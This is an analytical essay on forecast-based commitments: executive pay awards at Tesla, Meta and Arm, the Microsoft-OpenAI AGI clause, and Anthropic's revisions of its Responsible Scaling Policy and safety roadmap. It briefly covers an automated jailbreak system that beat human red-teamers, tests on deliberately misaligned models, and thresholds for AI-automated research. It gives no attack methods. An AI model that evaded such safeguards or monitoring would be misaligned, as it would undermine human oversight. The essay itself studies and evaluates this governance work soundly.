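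According to the summary Tesla sent to shareholders, an event such as a regulator blocking robotaxis can excuse missed operational milestones only if it happens after the third anniversary. The signed agreement, which takes precedence, has no such restriction. Under the agreement, such an event also waives the entire operational milestone requirement, including the profit goals. Suppose Tesla averages $3 trillion on all three measures in late 2028 but has met only one operational milestone. Musk would normally earn one part of the award, but he could earn three if a regulator had blocked robotaxis.

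A waiver for outside events is reasonable in principle. But if a regulator refuses to approve robotaxis because the software isn't safe enough, the original forecast of AI capability was wrong, and the waiver would excuse that error as if it were bad luck. Directors with no personal interest in the award decide whether the waiver applies. They must act in good faith, and their interpretation is final.

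All the operational milestones also stop applying if another company buys Tesla. Musk would then earn each part of the award whose market-value target the takeover price reached, so a $5 trillion sale would give him seven parts.

### Share-price hurdles at Meta and Arm

In March 2026 Meta gave stock options to several senior executives, but not to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. They were its first options for top executives since it went public in 2012, and were meant to retain those executives during costly competition in AI. The options come in seven sets, each worth exercising only if Meta's share price rises above that set's exercise price. According to Mint, the exercise prices range from $1,116.08 to $3,727.12, and the shares stood at $592.92 at the time.

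Each set of Meta's executive stock options unlocks at once if the shares reach that set's exercise price by 14 February 2028. Otherwise, according to the filing reproduced by OPI Insider (2026), six sixteenths of the set unlock on 15 February 2028 and another sixteenth unlocks each quarter until 15 August 2030, provided that the executive stays. Domain-b's *Meta boosts executive pay with stock options as AI talent race intensifies* gives March 2031 as the date when unused options expire.

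The 2028 deadline hardly affects whether the options unlock, because the fallback gives all of them to any executive who stays until August 2030. Whether they are profitable still depends on the share price. The next table assumes that the price swings by 40 per cent a year, as in the earlier example of stock options, and does not rise or fall on average.

| Exercise price | Yearly growth needed to reach it by February 2028 | By March 2031 | Chance of touching it by February 2028 | By March 2031 |
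|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,116.08 | 40% | 13.5% | 18% | 33% |
| $3,727.12 | 164% | 44.5% | Under 0.1% | 1.5% |

Meta's executives can therefore still profit from their options if the forecast behind them was wrong about timing, but not if it was too high. If the share price rose to $1,000 and stayed there until the options expired, shareholders would have gained 69 per cent, but the executives would earn nothing from the options. A Meta spokesperson said the awards will pay only if the company achieves "massive future success".

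The odds also change quickly. By late April the shares had risen to $671.34 (Fortune, 2026), so they needed to climb another 66 per cent to reach the lowest hurdle, down from 88 per cent about five weeks earlier. On the same assumptions, the chance of reaching it by February 2028 had risen from 18 to 26 per cent.

These hurdles don't measure the quality of Meta's AI. A stock market boom could lift the shares past $1,116 while its models fell behind, and the executives would be paid for luck. Robin Ferracone, a pay adviser quoted by Fortune (2026) in March, objects that such awards "create undue risk-taking". When the share price is far below a hurdle, executives gain from gambles that widen the range of possible results, and Meta planned to spend between $115 billion and $135 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI.

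The chip designer Arm proposed a similar award for its chief executive, Rene Haas, worth up to $800 million. According to Tom's Hardware's *Arm faces potential shareholder revolt over CEO's 'excessive' $800 million pay package*, he would earn a quarter of the shares if Arm's value reached $1 trillion by March 2029, half at $1.5 trillion by March 2030, and all of them at $2 trillion by March 2031. A missed target can roll forward to a later date, but unlike Meta's options, the shares cannot be earned just by staying at the company. ISS and Glass Lewis called the plan excessive and advised shareholders to vote against it at the meeting on 9 September 2026.

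### A contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019 and received exclusive rights to its technology that would last until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

The Information reported a more specific definition in the companies' agreement. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, AI systems had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and generate returns of around $100 billion or more for early investors. Returns are easier to measure than how AI compares with human workers. But they also depend on prices and competition, so a very capable system might never qualify if rivals sold something similar cheaply. OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, so its systems were unlikely to qualify early.

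In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They didn't publish the panel's membership or criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin*. They also made less of their agreement depend on the panel's decision, and in April 2026 they reduced that dependence further.

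| Microsoft's right | Microsoft (2025), October | Microsoft (2026), April |
|---|---|---|
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Exclusive cloud access to OpenAI's models for developers | Until AGI | Ended |

The October terms gave the two sides opposite interests in when the panel verified AGI. If OpenAI had owed Microsoft 10 per cent of $50 billion in annual revenue, a year's delay would have cost OpenAI $5 billion. Microsoft's net gain would have been smaller, because it owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI and so bore part of the cost. The panel could stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too soon, but its members would have had to apply a disputed definition with billions of dollars at stake.

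On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that their definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft announced that the revenue payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement didn't mention AGI, but the programmer Simon Willison took it to mean that the AGI clause was dead, "as far as I can tell" (Willison, 2026). The Decoder reported without qualification that the clause was gone.

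Fixed dates let both companies know when the payments stop without predicting when AGI will arrive, which is useful when forecasters disagree by years. The dates can still prove badly chosen. OpenAI would keep making payments that the October terms would have ended if AGI arrived in 2027, and Microsoft would lose payments that those terms would have continued if AGI hadn't arrived by 2030. The total cap limits the effect of underestimating OpenAI's revenue, because OpenAI will stop paying early if its revenue grows much faster than expected.

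### Early, late or renegotiated

| | What the terms depend on | Who measures it | If it comes early | If it comes late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | AI products, vehicles, profit and market value | Directors with no interest in the award | Musk can vote the earned shares at once, but normally owns them outright only from March 2033 | He loses unearned shares in September 2035 |
| Meta | Share price | The stock market | Options unlock at once | Options unlock by August 2030 but expire in March 2031 |
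| Arm | Market value | Arm, from a 60-day average share price | Haas waits until at least April 2031 for the shares | Missed steps can roll forward, until March 2031 |
| AGI clause, October 2025 | AI capability and, reportedly, investors' returns | OpenAI, then the expert panel | Revenue sharing ends sooner | Revenue sharing continues |

If Tesla buys a company for more than $20 billion, its agreement with Musk automatically adds the purchase price to every market-value target not yet reached. The agreement has no similar formula for AI progress. If better AI made robotaxis easy to build by 2028, the goal would stay at 1 million robotaxis, although Musk would still need to reach the accompanying market value.

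The directors could raise the goal only with Musk's written consent, which he has little reason to give unless they offer something in return, but he would presumably agree to lower it. The award is therefore easier to correct if the forecast was too optimistic than if it was too cautious. Investors criticised similarly one-sided adjustments in 2020.

Microsoft and OpenAI also needed each other's agreement, but both had something to trade. OpenAI could now sell through any cloud provider, while Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue and secured payments from OpenAI that AGI could no longer end. They agreed to this before either knew whether AGI would arrive before 2030. If the panel had been about to verify AGI, OpenAI would have had far less reason to promise payments through 2030.

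## Why were the early AI safety commitments rewritten?

A company that makes a safety promise to the public can rewrite it alone, whereas Microsoft needed OpenAI's consent to change their contract. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023. It has publicly recorded the changes and explained most of them, which makes the policy the best-documented example of if-then commitments in practice.

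The first version of Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, the company had to apply the strict ASL-3 safeguards, which protect a model against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. Version 3.0 withdrew that commitment in February 2026.

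### Four forecasts and what became of them

The first policy set no dates for dangerous capabilities, but it relied on four forecasts: that tests would show when a model had become dangerous, that a margin of computing power would give warning, that safeguards could be ready in time, and that other companies and governments would follow.

The first part to fail was the sixfold buffer of "effective compute" that Anthropic had planned to keep between its current models and the next threshold. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts just under ten months. If the pace of progress doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the buffer would last less than five months.

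Measuring the buffer requires knowing how much effective compute the dangerous capability will take. If a company believes it has a sixfold margin but a twofold increase would be enough to reach the capability, it has less than four months' warning at the ninefold annual rate. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions" (Anthropic, 2026). In one area it hadn't designed its tests to establish the buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly. Version 2.0 replaced the numerical buffer with a requirement to make informal estimates.

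The test results were also less clear than Anthropic had hoped. In February, the company called the preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are usually available by the time such a study ends.

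An ambiguous test can still trigger safeguards. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out the danger. The ambiguity was more harmful to the thresholds' second purpose, which was to convince other companies and governments that they should act too.

The forecast about safeguards was right for ASL-3 but looked wrong for the levels above it. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and found the cost reasonable. It had left the higher levels largely undefined, but expected them to include protection against the most capable state attackers. A report by the research organisation RAND, which Anthropic cites, describes that level of security as "currently not possible".

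Other companies partly followed Anthropic's example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the EU began to require developers to publish such documents. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would help with the safeguards no company could manage alone. By February 2026, it had concluded that government action on AI safety had been slow and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

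### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) gives his own reasons for the change, which he had wanted for about a year.

According to Karnofsky, the company chose the old policy's safeguards by asking what would keep the risk from a model acceptably low, without asking what it could build in time. The ASL-3 safeguards turned out to be achievable. For the next thresholds, people understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it so heavily that the effect would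 be similar.

Nobody had chosen the probability of meeting the commitments, known in bonus plans as the attainment probability. It followed from the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable and the time AI progress left to build them. Suppose a company expects to cross a threshold in 24 months and to need 60 months for the safeguards, with a standard deviation of 12 months on each estimate. The chance that the safeguards will be ready first is about 2 per cent, and keeping the promise would mean pausing for an average of three years. If the company expected the safeguards to take 30 months, the chance would be 36 per cent.

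Karnofsky then argues that a pause by one company would do little good. Some close rivals would treat it as an opportunity. The public might not be alarmed, because there is a wide "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't yet show that it is high. He fears that people would see a pause in that zone as a false alarm.

This meant Anthropic would lose a lot by declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, with little benefit to anyone else. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. The incentive resembles that of a manager whose sales are just short of her bonus target, except that the company gains by staying below the threshold.

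He also found that the distant goals had stopped motivating people. Work on ASL-3 had been urgent and focused. For ASL-4, people seemed to have to choose between trying long shots that would probably waste effort and making gradual improvements while hoping the requirements would not apply soon. He concluded that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

That fits the theory of bonuses. In the example above, finishing the safeguards a month sooner raises the chance of being ready by 2.2 percentage points if they take 30 months, but by only 0.25 points if they take 60. But a promise to pause should give the strongest incentive when a company is almost certain to be late, because each month it saves on the safeguards then shortens the pause by about a month. If the staff felt little urgency, they may have doubted that the company would really pause, or they may not have known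 how to speed up the work. Karnofsky's description of the goals as "daunting and abstract" suggests they didn't know how. But he also says he doesn't believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this.

Version 3.0 split the functions of the old thresholds among separate documents. It recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry, requires Anthropic to publish a report on its risks every three to six months, and replaces some of the old requirements with dated goals that the company grades publicly.

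### The case against the change

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change in advance, given that it wasn't going to keep its word. But he argues that the company broke promises that others had relied on when making decisions, and that this makes future agreements harder, both among AI developers and between developers and governments.

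The company and its staff had encouraged that reliance. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which announced the first version, said Anthropic had "formally committed" to the policy. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees had called it an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. They had contrasted it with vaguer assurances about not advancing the state of AI capabilities. This is one person's recollection, but it agrees with the policy's wording.

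Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revision and stated that key commitments might be dropped if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The concession matters because Anthropic benefited from the promise while people believed it. Job candidates, for example, could not easily tell a firm commitment from a current intention.

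A second objection is that a commitment matters most when it is hard to keep. A promise to install safeguards when they are ready and easy to adopt adds little to what a company would do anyway, so a company that withdraws its promise as the hard cases approach has kept only the least important part. People then learn to discount the next promise, as they do when a board forgives missed targets. thezvi therefore calls version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

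Other critics doubt that failed forecasts were the main reason. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* presented the change as a response to commercial pressure. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* gave that reading some support, reporting that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". An Anthropic spokesperson told City AM that the company had said from the beginning that it would need to revise the policy rapidly.

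### Failed forecasts or competition?

The change log in Anthropic's current policy allows a partial test of these explanations.

| Date | What Anthropic relaxed | Its stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The sixfold buffer, fixed tests and a three-month interval between tests | Testing methods could not support a precise buffer and changed too often to fix in advance, and the short interval rushed the work |
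| March 2025 | A promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one | Capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Protection against sophisticated insiders under the ASL-3 security standard | The threats that the standard addressed did not depend on such insiders |
| February 2026 | The promise to pause | If one company paused, developers with the weakest protections could set the pace |

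The 2024 changes fit the failed-forecast explanation best. The company had tried and failed to measure the buffer, and it kept the promise to pause. The revision also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which made the policy stricter in one respect.

The 2025 changes look worse for the company. On 14 May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 had to cover, and it activated ASL-3 the same month. Its stated reason is plausible, since the main worry was that many ordinary users might get help with weapons, and a few employees stealing the weights would add little to that risk. But Karnofsky adds that stopping theft by employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. The company may therefore have set its requirements partly by what it could build.

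The timing of the largest change partly supports the critics. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached the lower of its two AI research thresholds, the ability to automate entry-level research. Two weeks later, it withdrew its promise to pause. No pause was due that month, because reaching the lower threshold required only a written case about the risk, which the company was already preparing voluntarily. But Karnofsky opposed waiting until the last possible moment to make the change, partly because he thought that moment could be fairly soon. Anthropic thus dropped the commitment before it required a pause, while expecting that it would require one.

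City AM also noted that Anthropic was in a dispute with the US defence department that week over military use of its models. Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for about a year, so the dispute can't have started it, though it may have affected the timing.

Both explanations are needed. Without rivals, Anthropic could have kept its promise by pausing until its safeguards were ready, losing only time. If the safeguards had been on schedule, competition would have put much less pressure on the policy. The current text gives competition the larger role, attributing the change to "a collective action problem". Karnofsky puts more weight on flaws in the original design.

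The text also acknowledges that the situation it warns about, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones take the lead, "has not yet arisen". The company therefore replaced a policy based on one set of forecasts with a policy based on a new set, and nobody can check the new forecast unless a company pauses.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

The current policy still contains promises to delay in an appendix on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the company's threshold for automated AI research.

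| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have such a model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
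| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The first two promises do not cover what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards. Suppose five competitors are close behind and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of having strong safeguards. The chance that all five do is 33 per cent, and Anthropic would need strong evidence about each of them. Otherwise it has no obligation to delay, although it says in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing anyway.

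Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place unless it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

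The two rules differ most when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which is usually the case. OpenAI's safeguards then remain in place, because its clause lets it depart from its commitment only if certain conditions are met. Anthropic's promises to delay don't apply, because its first two clauses take effect only with evidence about other companies that is hard to get.

Neither rule is a contingent target of the kind used for bonuses. A furniture manager's target can fall with her rivals' sales because their sales show how much harder the weather made her job. A rival's weak safeguards don't make it harder for Anthropic to protect its own model, or make that model less dangerous. The argument for taking them into account is that one company's caution prevents less harm if criminals can get the same help elsewhere.

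Suppose a rival's safeguards fail against half of determined attackers and a more cautious company's fail against 5 per cent. If the failures are independent, 52.5 per cent of attackers succeed with at least one of the two models. If the cautious company relaxes its safeguards until they fail against 40 per cent, still slightly better than the rival's, that share rises to 70 per cent. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should forbid that step, even though its condition about keeping better safeguards than the rival would allow it.

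Both rules are closer to adjustable targets, since each company decides whether the conditions hold. At Anthropic, if a comparison with other developers' risks plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must both approve the risk report. The report must describe how Anthropic compares with its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. Under METR's stricter 2023 proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky quotes, a developer that continues because of its rivals should first exhaust other ways of preventing the danger. It should then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work is no longer safe.

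### Redefining the research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has changed more than any other. Version 2.0 introduced it in October 2024, and version 2.1 split it in two. The higher level was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration" in AI development. Version 3.0 described this as fitting two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year. Some readers took that to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 specified that AI capabilities must improve at twice the rate.

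Under the July 2026 version, a model would meet the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold would also be met if the company observed or expected progress at double both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. In that case, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

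The July revision made clear that the company would not count the threshold as met if AI only offset a slowdown, because overall progress would not have sped up and might never do so. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its former rate as older methods ran out, but AI tools restored it. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, yet the threshold would not be met. This rule is reasonable for detecting runaway growth but less suitable for detecting dependence on AI, because a company in that position would rely on AI for half of its progress and could already struggle to check the work.

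The revision took effect on 8 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated from the unredacted report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. The public version gave the factor only as less than 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

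The estimates are too imprecise to settle a difference that small. METR's later interval for the acceleration ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and the threshold of a doubling is well inside that range. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80 per cent of the acceleration could be due to AI. If so, the condition about automation was easier to judge than the doubling. Repeated rewriting since October 2024 had made the threshold more precise, but it was still impossible to tell whether the company had crossed it.

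### The threshold is met

Anthropic resolved the question with a forecast rather than with what it had observed in current models. On 2 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, it warned that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. An amended filing on 10 November, which Zinner quotes, says "we have met this threshold based on what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company's report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had said that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

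Basing decisions on expectations makes sense when evidence arrives late, because a safeguard that waits for the evidence starts too late. The company admits in the filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But outsiders can't examine the forecast, because the filing doesn't specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration the company expects or when, and the filing's redactions prevented METR from sharing forecasts it had seen.

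The determination came less than nine months after leaders said there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, so their concern about timing was well founded. The determination also strengthens the critics' case, because the promise to pause might have applied before the end of the year if the company had kept it. That isn't certain, because the old policy defined the threshold differently and gave the company strong reasons not to declare that it had been crossed.

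Karnofsky had predicted that the company would find it easier to be honest about risk once crossing a threshold no longer forced it to pause. The November decision fits that prediction. But the company announced it in a document for investors, who can sue if a company hides a known risk, so securities law may have encouraged the disclosure as much as the new policy did.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The policy's plan for this threshold includes doing ambitious security research, recording all critical AI development and using AI to search the records for threats, systematically checking how the company's models behave, and getting outside review of its risk reports. The plan does not require a pause. Anthropic had already begun some of the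 planned work and completed one part.

The first promise about competitors might require one. A company that expects its future models to meet the threshold arguably "will imminently develop" a highly capable model. But the promise applies only if there is also clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, and OpenAI has been pursuing an automated researcher of its own. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company had also said in the earlier filing that it was considering another update to the policy, to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

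### A delay outside the policy

On 30 November the company announced that it had slowed down anyway. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same essay. If a new model appeared every four months, a 14-day wait would take up about a ninth of the time between models, and the recommended wait would take up half to three-quarters.

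Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that companies must slow down enough to proceed safely. He presents the measures as voluntary first steps towards rules he wants legislators to impose on the whole industry. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training, moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

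The delay counts against the critics' simplest argument, that a company freed from its promise would never slow down for safety. Six weeks is a noticeable loss of time when, as Mathur reports, leading American developers are often only a few months apart. But the delay is far shorter than the pause of perhaps several years that Karnofsky thought the old policy could require, and the company chose the delay's length and conditions itself. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Unless the company publishes the standards it is using, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it met them or lowered them to begin on time.

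## Have dated AI safety goals been met on time?

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and began publishing dated goals for its own safety work. By the end of November it had closed seven of them. It clearly met four by their original dates, and whether it met the other three depends on how strictly one counts.

The goals appear in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) introduced. The policy calls them "ambitious, yet achievable" and says they are "not hard commitments". Many require several departments to cooperate on work that can conflict with commercial priorities, and the company hopes a public date will make the work harder to put off. It says its old ASL-3 requirements had the same effect.

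Anthropic may change a goal when it learns more about how to reduce a risk, but it says it will try not to weaken one simply because it can't achieve it. These grounds for changing a goal are loosely worded, since a company can nearly always describe work that has fallen behind as a lower priority. However, Anthropic keeps an unusually good record of its changes. It logs each one and keeps the old wording online. It also logged the correction of a misprint in the May version, which gave one deadline as 15 September instead of 30 September (Anthropic, 2026).

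### Twelve goals in eight months

The first table covers the closed goals, using the wording and dates in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). "February" means 19 February 2026.

| Goal | Set | Due | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | February | 1 April | High | Two under way by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on data retention | February | 1 April | High | Finished on 29 March |
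| Publish policy proposals for governments | February | 1 July | None | Published on 10 June, counted as met on 8 July |
| Check training and models against Claude's constitution | February | 1 October | Moderate, high for some parts | Partly done, retired on 19 October |
| Build an internal team and method that match outside hackers at defeating safeguards | February | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Completed on 6 October |
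| Study extreme security practices, phase 1 | 2 April | 15 May, moved to 30 September | None | "Broadly achieved" by the new date |
| Build a prototype that proves which model produced an output | 2 April | 30 September | None | Completed on 30 September |

Five goals were still open in the October version of the Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), and none had come due by the end of November.

| Open goal | Set | Due |
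|---|---|---|
| Propose how governments can support independent evaluators inside AI companies | 19 October | 15 December 2026 |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | February | 1 January 2027 |
| Record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records | February | 1 January 2027 |
| Propose ways to control the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 19 October | 15 January 2027 |
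| Complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements | February | 1 July 2027 |

On 5 May, ten days before the first phase of the security study was due, Anthropic rescheduled it so that the same people could work on the list of security improvements, which it thought would do more for safety. It also doubted that isolated computer networks would be practical within one to two years. By October it was planning to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". That is a much smaller step than isolating the whole company, but the May forecast now looks too pessimistic.

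The data-retention report was meant to lead to a second goal. Anthropic had promised that within six weeks it would publish one or announce that it wouldn't, and on 5 May it announced that it wouldn't. It had started a large project on the subject and thought its internal processes would put enough pressure on staff without a public date. That may be true, but it is an argument against having a Roadmap at all, since Anthropic set it up to supply that pressure.

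### Who decides that a goal is met

The goal on defeating safeguards had the clearest test. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, and it wanted an internal method at least as good as all of them combined. It built an automated system and tested it against three generations of its classifiers, using the same eight questions the outsiders had faced. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied it in the other. It took one to two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months.

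That strong result came 87 days early. It doesn't perfectly match the original goal, which covered chemical and biological weapons, because the comparison covered only biological ones. Anthropic itself judged its own findings to be "more substantial in aggregate", and it has promised but not yet published a fuller account.

The policy goal was easier to meet. Anthropic had promised "ambitious" proposals, and it counted its Advanced AI Framework towards that goal. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the company's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, which supports calling them ambitious. Still, it is hard to imagine a proposal from Anthropic that would not have qualified. The goal due in January 2027 is almost impossible to miss, because Anthropic could also meet it by explaining why it has no proposal.

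The constitution goal is the hardest to grade. Claude's constitution is a public document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The company kept it up to date and reported how well its models followed it. It also planned to test its safety arguments by examining models it had deliberately made misaligned, but did this less extensively than intended. A planned check of training data found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely.

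Anthropic retired its alignment goal 18 days after it was due, without grading it as met or missed, and the Roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment. Stopping a check that finds nothing is sensible if the check works.

The company had also changed the wording in July, calling this a clarification. Originally, it had 90 days to update the public constitution after a relevant internal update. Now the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new text. If training and testing that model took four months, the public could wait seven months instead of three. There is a good reason for the new rule, which keeps the public text matched to the models in use, but it is also easier to meet.

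### How many goals make a record

On a strict count, Anthropic met four of seven goals on time. This count leaves out the constitution goal, the postponed study, and the choice of security projects, the last because the log dates it only as "by April 2nd", a day after the deadline. A lenient count adds the study and the choice of security projects, making six of seven.

Whether the count is four or six successes in seven can change which success rate the evidence favours. Suppose the true chance of success is either 50 or 70 per cent for every goal. Exactly six successes would be about four and a half times as likely at 70 per cent as at 50, while exactly four would be slightly more likely at 50.

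More goals would help. If the true rate is 70 per cent, the share of successes among n goals varies around that figure with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/n). For 50 per cent to lie two standard deviations away,

2 × √(0.21/n) = 0.20, so n = 21

With 21 goals, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points. With seven it is 17, so the 20-point difference is only slightly larger than chance would ordinarily produce. Even 21 is a minimum, because a company with a true rate of 70 per cent would show a gap of less than two standard deviations about half the time. An outsider would need about 37 goals to recognise such a company four times in five while wrongly crediting one with a true rate of 50 per cent only one time in 20.

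Anthropic closed seven goals in eight months. At that pace, it would have closed 21 by about February 2028. The calculation also assumes that the goals succeed or fail independently, which is not quite true, because the company delayed one to speed up another.

Even a long record would not show whether the goals were calibrated, because Anthropic hasn't published the odds it intended. One reader may take "moderate confidence" to mean 50 per cent and another 75. So far, Anthropic has done better on the goals in which it had more confidence. It finished both of its high-confidence goals on time or within about a day of the deadline, although they involved only writing a report and choosing projects. Of the two with moderate confidence, it finished one early and retired the other. If it had given odds of 90 and 60 per cent instead, readers could have calculated that three of the four goals should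 be expected to succeed.

Withdrawn goals can distort a company's record. If a company sets 20 goals, is on course to meet ten, and withdraws six of the other ten before their deadlines, its published record will show ten successes from 14 goals, or 71 per cent. An outsider who knew only that record would overestimate the company's success rate, which is 50 per cent across all 20 goals, and more data of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

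### OpenAI's four years

OpenAI disbanded the team behind the best-known dated goal in AI safety long before the deadline. In July 2023 the company announced that it aimed to solve within four years the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It created a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

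Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share.

OpenAI's goal is not due until July 2027. Even then it would be hard to grade, because OpenAI never defined what would count as solving the problem. The only date was four years away, so outsiders had no earlier point at which to see that the work was behind. The promise of computing power was easier to check, and problems appeared there first. The goals in Anthropic's Roadmap are far smaller, but most were due within a year, so the company has had to account for them.

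The two companies' records can't be compared fairly. Writing a policy proposal in four months and solving alignment in four years are such different tasks that finishing the first on time is weak evidence about anyone's chance of finishing the second on time.

### The date by which safeguards are needed

A company can meet every deadline it sets and still be too late if the danger arrives first. For this reason, the Roadmap includes a capability forecast. Anthropic thought it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, and it expected to achieve most of its goals by then.

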